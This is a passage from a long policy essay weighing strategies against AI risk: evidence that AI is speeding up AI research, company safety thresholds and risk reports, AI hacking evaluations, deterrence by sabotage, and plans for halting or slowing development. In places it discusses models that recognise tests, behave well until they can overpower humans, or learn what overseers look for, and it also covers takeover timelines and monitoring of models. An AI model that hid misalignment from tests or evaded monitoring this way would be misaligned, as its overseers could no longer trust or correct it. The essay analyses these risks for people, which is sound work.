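| Extending the trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The dates are close together but not independent, since they rely heavily on METR's estimate or on what AI companies and their staff report. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they warn that their modelling may contain errors. A forecast that moved this far in three months could move back. Other forecasts are slower, such as a simple METR model, cited by IFP, in which AI does over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

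#### Whether AI caused the speed-up

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely accepted METR's findings at first but then had second thoughts. METR ruled out training compute as the main cause but did not rule out the compute that researchers use for experiments. It would make sense for a company to give its researchers more chips if they became more productive. If Anthropic had doubled the growth rate of its experimental compute, this alone would have made progress 1.24 times as fast, according to one published model.

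Tadepalli also doubts how much AI helps each researcher. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported working up to 12 times faster with AI. Even a factor of seven would mean that the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its frontier models. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the latest models rather than go back to GPT-5.2, the median answer was 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their team's compute. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to researchers working about 1.3 times faster and overall progress being only 1.10 to 1.12 times faster. Tadepalli thinks the true effect is somewhat larger. OpenAI's question also leaves out any help researchers already got from GPT-5.2.

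Anthropic may instead have had a one-time gain. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist noted that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited that jump to AIs doing research. Anthropic's jump came in late 2025, so it may be the same improvement arriving later. METR partly agrees. It thinks factors other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025, but it attributes most of the current acceleration to AI.

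Davidson's reading falls between these views. The assessment shows that AI research can go about twice as fast without running out of chips, which is evidence against the almost immediate bottleneck that some economists expected, but it does not show that research could go ten times as fast. Davidson always thought a later bottleneck was more plausible, and concludes that full automation of AI research is closer than expected but that an intelligence explosion is far from inevitable.

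A speed-up from extra chips or a new training method will fade when the company can no longer add chips or has used up the method, while one from AI research labour could compound. In the short run, a doubled pace halves the time available for repairs, whatever the cause.

#### The fall in pretraining loss

In November, OpenAI published a second piece of evidence, its models' losses on a sample of the company's own code (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to whatever came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to data for 13 models trained since GPT-3.5. They found that loss fell by about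 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

This does not mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while later stages of training improved the models enormously. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability measure. Slow progress in pretraining before 2026 also makes the later pace look more dramatic.

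Another explanation for the break is more ordinary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research at once, using compute it had in reserve. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. On this account, the line is steep because a backlog of improvements arrived together. The next few models should settle the question, because progress would slow once the backlog was used up, whereas a feedback loop would sustain it.

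Neither set of data shows that superintelligence would soon follow a superhuman AI researcher. Tadepalli considers this step the main point of disagreement, since AI may need scarce data from fields outside AI research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found some evidence that gains are uneven. Progress sped up on three of its four measures around the time reasoning models arrived, but not on the fourth, which gives models five attempts at writing code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that companies had not been training for that kind of task.

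### Meeting each risk as it comes

The best-known case for gradual adjustment is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They argue that a better model changes little until people build useful products with it and organisations learn to use those products and rearrange their work around them. This process is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, which leaves time to find faults and write rules.

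Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what a system can do from what people let it do. A capable system needs access to money, machinery or other computers to cause harm, and its owners can limit that access, audit its actions and install ways to stop it. They would rather make society more resilient than impose drastic restrictions, which they fear would concentrate AI in a few hands. Luuk's simulations give this view some support, since mandatory approvals at a few points reduced a superintelligence's speed advantage over an ordinary agent in digital work from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

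Slow adoption offers less protection when AI companies use their own models. Anthropic can use a new model for AI research the day it finishes training, without waiting for hospitals or banks to trust it. Companies also have a strong reason to give research agents wide access, because requiring approvals slows the research. The normal-technology view therefore depends on limits to automated research inside the companies, or on bottlenecks that prevent fast research from producing dangerous systems.

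Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote that "normal" did not mean small or predictable effects. They and members of the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes a rapid intelligence explosion, wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the project published in November 2025. The two sides agreed that a sufficiently general and capable AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived and came into use soon, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. They mainly disagreed about whether such a system was near.

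#### Company safety frameworks

AI companies have written a version of the step-by-step approach into their safety frameworks. Under such a framework, a company identifies a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it and commits to stronger safeguards once a model reaches that threshold. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own. The approach is appealing because a company only has to keep its safeguards ahead of its current models, without settling how dangerous AI will eventually be.

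This requires the company to notice when it reaches a threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes Anthropic's threshold for automated research. It is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and the speed-up plausibly comes from AI and not from extra compute or other resources. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks it already has.

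Anthropic's assessments of whether it had reached the threshold were inconsistent. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version that METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and it said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. A threshold of two is not much use if the plausible range runs from 1.1 to 2.9, and the company that would have to pay for extra safeguards also decides which estimate to believe.

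Pachocki suggests a threshold that is easier to measure. Companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not pass a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. In reply, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and welcomed the idea of shared measures. But Kaplan warns that limits based on loss have drawbacks. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a much stronger model.

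#### Thresholds set in advance

IFP's 2026 plan responds to the AI company employees who asked for the means to slow automated research. IFP found real evidence that AI companies are automating their research, but much less evidence about how far this would accelerate AI or how dangerous that would be. It therefore wants governments to prepare by having experts work out which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety research, strengthening society's defences or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

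People who disagree about the future could accept such a policy. Someone who expects no acceleration should also expect nobody to reach the thresholds, and so gives up little by agreeing to them. IFP's 23 preparatory measures include company transparency, research on ways to verify what data centres are doing, and at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. IFP chose measures that should be worth having even if the danger turns out to be small, and that would not put cautious companies at a disadvantage or create a regulator that others could easily misuse.

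IFP says that AI could still improve much faster under its plan than it does today, which is far faster than supporters of a halt would accept. The plan also leaves open which activities the thresholds should cover and how long policymakers have to decide. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, companies might pass the levels the experts meant to regulate before the experts finish their analysis.

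### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic's second risk report, which covers its models up to July 2026, offers a test of the step-by-step approach. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in the previous report, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment that shows up everywhere is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe in most of the remaining cases. Anthropic lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they get bigger.

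METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Outside reviewers have also found gaps in how AI companies monitor their own models.

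The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. They agreed with the company about the present risk. Supporters of gradual adjustment can reasonably say that this is how the approach should work. A company makes its argument, independent experts find the weak points, and the company can fix them while its models are still too weak to do the worst damage.

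But the argument that risk is low because models have limited abilities weakens as those abilities grow. To keep the risk low, Anthropic would need better evidence about alignment or stronger safeguards before its models became capable enough to overcome the existing safeguards. It might have several years at the usual pace of progress, but half as long if progress has doubled in speed. It may also have trouble telling when its models have reached that point, because they now do so well on its best task-based tests of automated research that the tests no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.

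METR's reviews of the section on automated research show the same difficulty. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion of low risk, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that the risk had been low for the models of 15 July, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Between July and November, Anthropic and other developers kept building stronger models.

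This evidence supports only a narrower version of the third premise, not the claim that correction will fail. In the narrower version, developers can still recover from mistakes with present models but have not shown that they can keep doing so at the present pace. That is enough to make a faster pace dangerous. Whether it justifies halting frontier development for decades depends on how long better tests and safeguards would take to develop.

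### Whether a warning would come in time

People who prefer to adjust step by step usually expect small disasters before large ones. The hacking incidents of 2026 fit that expectation, since they did little damage and led companies to investigate and retrain their models. MIRI expects warnings to stop being useful once a misaligned system is capable enough to behave well until it can win a conflict with humans. Both views could be right about different systems. A reckless model that cannot hide its mistakes gives plenty of warning, but its good behaviour after retraining is little evidence of how a successor that can hide them would behave.

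They also disagree about what a warning would look like. Anthropic's would include AI doubling the speed of research, and IFP's would be an activity crossing a threshold set in advance. The AI Futures Project thinks METR's findings already justify a pause or a substantial slowdown. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Tadepalli thinks the same findings are evidence only about AI research. On that reasoning, rapid improvement at messy work in other fields, where AI cannot easily check its answers, would be a clearer sign.

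A warning helps only if people respond to it before an irreversible accident happens. To use invented numbers, if a serious but recoverable accident is ten times as likely as an irreversible one in any month, there is a 91% chance that the recoverable accident comes first. The table shows the chance that it comes first and that governments finish responding before an irreversible accident.

| Monthly hazard of irreversible failure | Response takes 12 months | Response takes 2 months |
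|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81% | 89% |
| 5% | 50% | 82% |

The table assumes that people recognise the accident as a warning, that their response works, and that the ratio of ten to one stays the same as AI improves. If stronger systems become better at avoiding small, visible mistakes, that ratio falls. A long period without accidents could then mean either that alignment is working or that the systems have learned what people look for.

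Even if a warning is likely, much depends on how quickly governments respond, and they can respond faster only by preparing beforehand. IFP and MIRI both want much of this preparation to start now, including work on ways to check what data centres are doing. IFP hopes it will let development continue safely, while MIRI hopes it will make a halt possible.

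## Why racing, deterrence and light regulation are rejected

An AI system that obeys its owner perfectly could still provoke a war, keep a dictator in power or help a terrorist make a virus. The fourth premise is that light regulation, a national race and deterrence by sabotage each add a risk of misuse, war or lock-in to the risk of losing control. All three have serious defenders, who have suggested ways to remove the worst faults.

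### Light regulation and the spread of dangerous abilities

Some supporters of light regulation point to its quick economic benefits and also argue that several competing companies are safer than one national project, because no single group holds all the power. Barnett and Scher doubt this, because someone could still use a powerful model for extortion or a power grab. They also expect AI to make wealth far more unequal even with many developers.

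Their larger worry is that dangerous abilities would spread. A trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, are stored in computer files. If a company publishes them, anyone with enough chips can run the model and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, and the company can't take the files back. Theft also creates a copy that the company doesn't control, though a government that stole one would probably guard it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney thought China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to.

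Measurements of hacking ability show that a company's head start can last only months. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones. AISI later found a smaller gap, about four months according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI warned that open models might not match the bigger jumps that closed models made after February 2026.

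Those jumps were large. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest practice network without human help in every completed run. This network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed every time.

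A real attack would be harder in some respects, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access. Even so, Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model needed only about five hours to complete the test. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. If open models stay four months behind, anyone could download one with this hacking skill by about April 2027, or by about October 2027 if the gap is ten months.

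AISI also tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can reliably complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, which would make it 2.8 times as long after a year. Three months later it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would make it 5.9 times as long. Newer models have since exceeded the earlier projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

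Companies can't easily leave hacking ability out of their products. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes AISI's view that this ability increasingly comes as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy. A company can still keep its weights private, train the model to refuse dangerous requests and watch for misuse, but under light regulation much of this depends on its own diligence. In *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, a post from the campaign group ControlAI, Bilge (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether its models were too dangerous. OpenAI had just said that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking capabilities in one of them.

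Requiring developers to secure their models and banning open release of the most capable ones would remove much of the misuse risk, but only from models built in countries that passed such laws. Leading Chinese companies increasingly release their models openly, so American rules alone would not stop capable models from spreading. Better security also would not protect against a misaligned system that its own developer is running.

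### Building defences first

Barnett and Scher describe defensive acceleration, which Vitalik Buterin proposed in 2023, as a plan to use advanced AI to keep protective technology ahead of weapons. If that worked, nobody would have to conquer a rival or police the world's computers. Good defences would work against accidents as well as attacks, and might limit the damage from a misaligned AI.

The plan looks fairly promising for software. Defenders can use the same models as attackers to look for flaws, and a company can send a fix to all its customers within hours. AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, because defenders can use the strongest systems before everyone else has something similar. A gap of four months may be enough for a large technology company, but a hospital with old computers and few technical staff could easily need longer.

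Biological attacks are harder to defend against. An attacker only has to succeed once, and after someone releases a new virus, defenders have to detect it, design a vaccine, make billions of doses and persuade people to take them.

There is less direct evidence about how much AI helps with such attacks. AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025, in fields including chemistry and biology. Testers can have a model try to break into a practice network, but no responsible tester would make and release a dangerous virus to test a model's advice. They have to study parts of the task separately, so they could miss a difficulty that would defeat a real attacker.

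Imperfect defences can be worth building, especially if few people have the means to attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 groups could attempt a catastrophic attack and each has an independent 0.1% chance of success in a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. Defences that cut each group's chance to a tenth would lower this to about 10%. Limiting the means of attack to ten groups would lower it to 1% without any new defences, and doing both would lower it to 0.1%.

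A modified version of Buterin's plan would therefore restrict access as well as build defences. Companies that make DNA to order could check who is buying it and what it is for, and Barnett and Scher think such monitoring could reduce some biological risks at small cost. They also suggest AI systems could do some of the surveillance and then have their memories wiped, so that officials learn only about real threats.

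The modified version still offers no good protection against a misaligned superintelligence. People could hardly design defences against something that outthinks all of them, so they would need a similarly capable AI to help, and they would have to align that AI first.

### The case for a national project

Someone who thinks superintelligence is coming whatever governments do may prefer a careful democracy to build it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* is the best-known statement of this view.

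A US government project could lengthen the American lead by combining the companies' chips and staff, and it could use some of that lead to work on safety. Once ahead, it could offer other countries a share of the benefits, which might persuade them to accept American control peacefully.

Barnett and Scher reply that too many things have to go right. The next table restates their seven kinds of failure as seven steps, each with an invented probability of success that assumes the earlier steps have succeeded.

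| What has to go right | Chance of success | Attempts that fail at this step |
|---|---|---|
| The United States keeps its lead | 80% | 20% |
| Dangerous abilities do not spread | 80% | 16% |
| Rivals do not start a war over the project | 85% | 10% |
| Available chips and methods are good enough | 90% | 5% |
| Developers align the system | 60% | 20% |
| The system provides a decisive strategic advantage | 70% | 9% |
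| The government uses it effectively and without tyranny | 80% | 4% |

Every step is more likely than not to succeed, but multiplying the seven probabilities gives only a 16% chance that the whole plan works.

Not all of the other 84% of attempts end in catastrophe. If chips turned out to be inadequate, the government would have wasted a great deal of money, but everyone would survive. Counting only the failures from spread, war, misalignment and misgovernment gives a 49% chance of disaster. That figure is approximate, because a government might fail at the last step by being too cautious to use its advantage, and losing the lead, which isn't counted, could be disastrous if China then built a misaligned system.

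Multiplying the chances of each step can also understate the chance of success if the steps have a common cause. Good security, for instance, would help both to keep the lead and to stop dangerous models spreading. Suppose the project is equally likely to be well run or badly run, and that a well-run project has a 95% chance of passing each step and a badly run one has a 60% chance. The average is 77.5%, which gives 17% when multiplied across seven steps. But the true chance of success is 36%, because a well-run project is likely to pass every step.

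Some steps in the national project's plan work against each other. Secrecy protects the lead, but a rival that can't see what the project is doing may assume the worst and attack. Moving slowly helps with alignment but gives China time to catch up. Anyone who estimates each step's chance of success separately, assuming the policy that best suits that step, will be too optimistic about the whole plan. A halt would also need several things to go right, so a low chance of success for the national project doesn't by itself show that a halt is safer.

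#### What has changed since 2024

Aschenbrenner's plan relies on AI systems that do AI research. That part now looks more realistic, because METR's autumn assessment suggests that such systems have already begun to speed up progress at Anthropic.

The US lead over China is a weaker point in the case for racing. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China is only about six months behind. A project with that lead could spend at most six months on extra safety work before China caught up, while Barnett and Scher think the necessary research might take decades. Leads are also hard to measure. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that cost much less to develop than American frontier models, and senior US policymakers said it had surprised them.

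Amodei, whose 2024 essay was the scenario's other main source, now wants to slow frontier development. Some national security analysts have also turned against racing. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, argues that an all-out race endangers the United States because each side expects the winner to gain overwhelming and lasting power.

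It isn't clear that the winner of a race to superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage over other countries. A superintelligence would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, and Wildeford and Delaney think other countries could probably protect their weapons well enough to strike back. In that case the United States would have risked a war for an advantage it didn't get. MIRI thinks that even a successful national project would not bring stable control, because the AI systems would sooner or later end up with the power. That claim holds only if alignment fails.

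#### Versions that aim lower

The project could aim for a specific military or economic advantage and stop well short of superintelligence. Barnett and Scher suggest AI workers that could replace people in ordinary jobs, which might make the United States much richer without pushing capabilities higher. This would reduce the risk of losing control, but it would do less to reduce the risk of war, because other governments could not easily check that the project intended to stop there.

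They also suggest using the project as a step toward a halt. With all American frontier work in one place, the government would have fewer developers to stop, and it could assign the project's staff to develop ways of checking that other countries had stopped too. But leaders who had spent years trying to win would have to notice the danger while racing and then give up much of their power.

Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare ways of countering an enemy's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or restrict progress. Another RAND publication argues that countries or companies that lose the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if they withstood its dangers better. If coming second were no longer disastrous, governments would have less reason to race or to attack whoever was winning. This is a good reply to the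 objection about war, but it offers little protection if alignment is hard, because developers would keep building stronger systems.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that governments would sabotage a rival's AI project to stop the rival gaining lasting dominance. It calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If sabotage and strikes on data centres were not enough, an attacker could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

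MAIM works differently from mutual assured destruction, despite the similar name. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, so its weapons have to survive the first strike and it has to know who fired. Under MAIM, a government attacks a project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) make this point in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, who found that MAIM lacked most of the features that make nuclear deterrence reliable. It is a fair answer to their points about surviving an attack and identifying the attacker, but it leaves open whether governments could see a dangerous project or stop one.

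The strongest argument for MAIM is that it requires very little trust. Spies already watch foreign AI companies, and military hackers prepare attacks on important computer systems. Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals would refuse a voluntary halt unless they could detect cheating and stop it. In their view, the ability to sabotage each other's projects gives countries a reason to accept inspections.

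#### Seeing a dangerous project

Governments also need to know what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks proposes a red line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could react. Companies also automate their research gradually, so there may be no clear moment when they cross the line. Evidence from 2026 supports this objection. Progress at Anthropic seems to have doubled in speed while people were still doing part of the research.

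Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without an exact threshold. The United States has said it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested the limit. They also expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time for warnings and small attacks. If it took days or weeks, they would want governments to agree on an earlier threshold.

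For deterrence to work, a government would still have to know how close its rival was to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that counting chips and data centres is not enough, because a new algorithm or a better way of learning from data could matter just as much. He cites DeepSeek's success as one example. Research spread across many places would also be hard to monitor, and spying for deterrence looks much like spying to steal technology.

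A government might miss a rival's superintelligence project and lose everything, or mistake a harmless project for one and start a war. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is close to superintelligence. Spies would detect this 90% of the time, but would also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years when the rival wasn't close. Only about a third of the alarms would be real. If inspections cut the false alarm rate to 1%, about 83% would be real.

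Each side would also know that the other might panic, and a government that expected an attack on its project could attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence has this problem, with or without MAIM, and that agreed warnings and inspections would reduce it. They are probably right that MAIM is safer than a secret race with no rules. But advocates of a halt compare MAIM with an agreement not to race at all.

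#### Sabotage that works in time

The next difficulty is stopping a project rather than just disrupting it. Developers watch training closely, so they might spot interference and go back to a saved copy of the model. Even Stuxnet, the well-known malicious software that destroyed uranium centrifuges in Iran, probably damaged only 11% of those it could have reached. MIRI adds that in exercises where players act out a superintelligence race, the United States and China often sabotage each other, but the attacks have slowed AI development without ever stopping it. This is a small sample of games, though the Stuxnet figure is consistent with their results.

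A project that needs 18 months of work still finishes after 33 months if a rival attacks every six months and each attack destroys three months' progress. To prevent it from ever finishing, the rival has to undo at least as much with each attack as the developers achieve between attacks. The rival also has to keep finding new methods, because the developers will repair whatever weakness it used last time.

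Hendrycks and Khoja think present AI projects are unusually vulnerable. Their data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. The supply of advanced chips depends on so few companies that a powerful country could block it for months or years. Protecting all this would take money and time that the developers would rather spend on AI.

Cutting the power would probably not be enough. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. The white paper is about whether American officials could shut down a runaway AI. A foreign attacker could do things that officials can't, such as blowing up the generators, but an attack on that scale is much more likely to start a war.

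That danger may discourage the attacker as well. Wildeford and Delaney point out that China could risk a nuclear response if it launched a sufficiently damaging cyberattack on the United States. The developer, though, may have little to fear from sabotage alone. According to a RAND analysis that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, a government that gives up its AI programme is about as badly off as one that loses it to an attack. If sabotage is the worst it faces, a determined government might as well carry on with its programme.

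Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence altogether. Threats could steer a government away from the riskiest methods, and protecting a project would leave less money for research. If the government went ahead anyway, its rivals would know what it intended. This is a reasonable argument that MAIM could delay superintelligence, but a much weaker argument that it could provide safety for decades. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which considers deterrence promising, also finds it implausible that threats could permanently halt AI. It warns that if developers became very good at resisting cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missile strikes, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

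Barnett and Scher note that MAIM also requires projects to be secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for rival governments to spy on and sabotage. That may have been possible when governments were far better at hacking than anyone else. If a model as skilled as GPT-6.2 Astra becomes free to download, almost any group could attempt attacks that once needed a government's resources, and a project that a foreign state could break into might be open to criminals too.

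#### Drawing the line earlier

MIRI suggests drawing the red line earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at the large collections of chips needed for frontier AI. Governments can see these more easily than they can judge a model's abilities, and they would have more time to respond. But the world would give up some useful AI along with the dangerous kind.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose AI-assisted inspections of data centres and devices that show where chips are. Countries would need such measures before they could trust any precise limit. MIRI sees a circular problem, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't see, yet MAIM relies on that threat to gain the right to inspect. The government might have to threaten something else to get inspections started. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would rather begin with mutual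 restraint, reassurance and resilience than with threats of preventive war.

Earlier limits and reliable inspections would answer much of the objection to MAIM about visibility, and MAIM would then forbid most of what a halt forbids. War would be less likely if countries accepted the limits willingly, but it would still be possible because somebody might break them. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposed an international moratorium in 2023 and said its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". A halt enforced that way would also rely on the threat of force, so its risk of war depends on how often anyone would have to carry it out.

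## A halt of decades compared with slower development or a limited pause

The fifth premise in the case for a halt of decades is that neither slower development nor a limited pause lowers the risk enough. Someone who rejects racing, deterrence and light regulation may still see no need for so long a halt, since governments could instead slow frontier development, or stop it for a year or two while safety research catches up. Judging the premise requires estimating how quickly research can make AI safer and how long rival governments would keep an agreement.

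### Why supporters want decades

Barnett and Scher expect that a halt would need to last decades because alignment is an immature science. AI developers have no theory that predicts what goals a training run will produce, and they can't reliably identify those goals afterwards. Bridge engineers, by contrast, can calculate how much weight a bridge will bear before building it.

Some of the problems may not have appeared yet. A model can't behave differently during a test unless it can recognise the test, so nobody could study that fault in a real model until models were capable enough to recognise tests. Extra money may also do little to speed up the work. If researchers had to solve four problems in order and each took five years, they would need 20 years however many people they hired.

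A halt with a fixed end date could therefore end too early, so supporters usually make the end depend on evidence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty, which would stop dangerous advances until AI development could go on without catastrophic risk. The halt might last decades, but people could keep using present systems that are safe. An international body could change the rules, presumably once researchers had produced convincing safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system stays below a stated level of risk.

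In its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, the campaign group ControlAI proposes that countries pass rules to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Governments would use the time to set up a stable system of international oversight. Researchers would use it to develop the science needed to build powerful AI that people can control, though ControlAI does not promise that superintelligence will be safe after the 20 years.

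A fixed number of years gives governments something to plan around, but they would face strong pressure to restart when the time was up, whether or not the research was finished. MIRI's open-ended condition avoids this problem, but nobody has said exactly what evidence would satisfy it, so a very cautious committee could keep the halt going indefinitely.

### Stopping progress and approving it

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes two jobs that an international agreement might do, "red-lighting" (halting further progress) and "green-lighting" (approving another step once it is safe enough). Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity.

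Red-lighting is easier than green-lighting, because inspectors only have to establish that nobody is training a stronger model. To green-light a model, people from rival countries have to agree that it is safe, and Carlsmith thinks they would struggle to do that without sharing algorithms and other secrets. Supporters of a halt can postpone this problem, but if the halt starts to fail after a few years, the problem could become urgent before anyone has solved it.

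Every plan that ends in superintelligence requires a decision to proceed at some point. A long halt postpones that decision until researchers know more, while slower development requires it almost immediately and then repeatedly.

### Ten years of supervised development

The most detailed plan for slower development is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, which recommends a course called Plan A. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the group's view that people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. The plan is written as a story in which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the United States and China had not stepped in.

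In the story, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029 and stop all new training for about a year. They locate nearly all the world's advanced chips and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. Training then restarts under a limit on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate. By 2035, AI is as good as top human experts, and the governments stop raising the limit. Huge numbers of these AI systems spend the next few years on alignment research. In 2040, once people are very confident that alignment is solved, the governments allow superintelligence.

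Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains why the group thinks the expert-level systems would be safe enough to use even if they were not aligned. Connections out of their data centres would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor everything the models did. These precautions would not contain a superintelligence, so the plan stops short of building one until alignment is solved. If alignment stays unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely, according to the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

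This slower development is slow only compared with an uncontrolled intelligence explosion. According to the interview, just 8% of Americans would still have paid work by the mid-2030s.

The group also describes Plan S, a full shutdown. Its preferred version would stop all capability progress for at least three to five years, then resume it much more slowly than Plan A would. The planned restart makes this version closer to a limited pause than to MIRI's halt, though other versions aim for a shutdown of more than 25 years.

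| Proposal | How long development stops | What allows it to continue |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Potentially decades | Development no longer carries catastrophic risks |
| *A Narrow Path* | 20 years without superintelligence | Stable oversight and a science of controllable AI |
| Plan S, the group's preferred version | At least 3 to 5 years | The world has agreed on a safe way forward |
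| Plan A | About a year from 2029, then from 2035 to 2040 | Joint approval of each step, and very high confidence in alignment before superintelligence |

The AI Futures Project is not firmly against Plan S. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the group as saying that people should prefer Plan S if they expect the agreement to be stable and don't think stronger AI would help much with safety, and Plan A if they expect the agreement to be unstable and think stronger AI would be both helpful and safe.

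#### Who would approve each step

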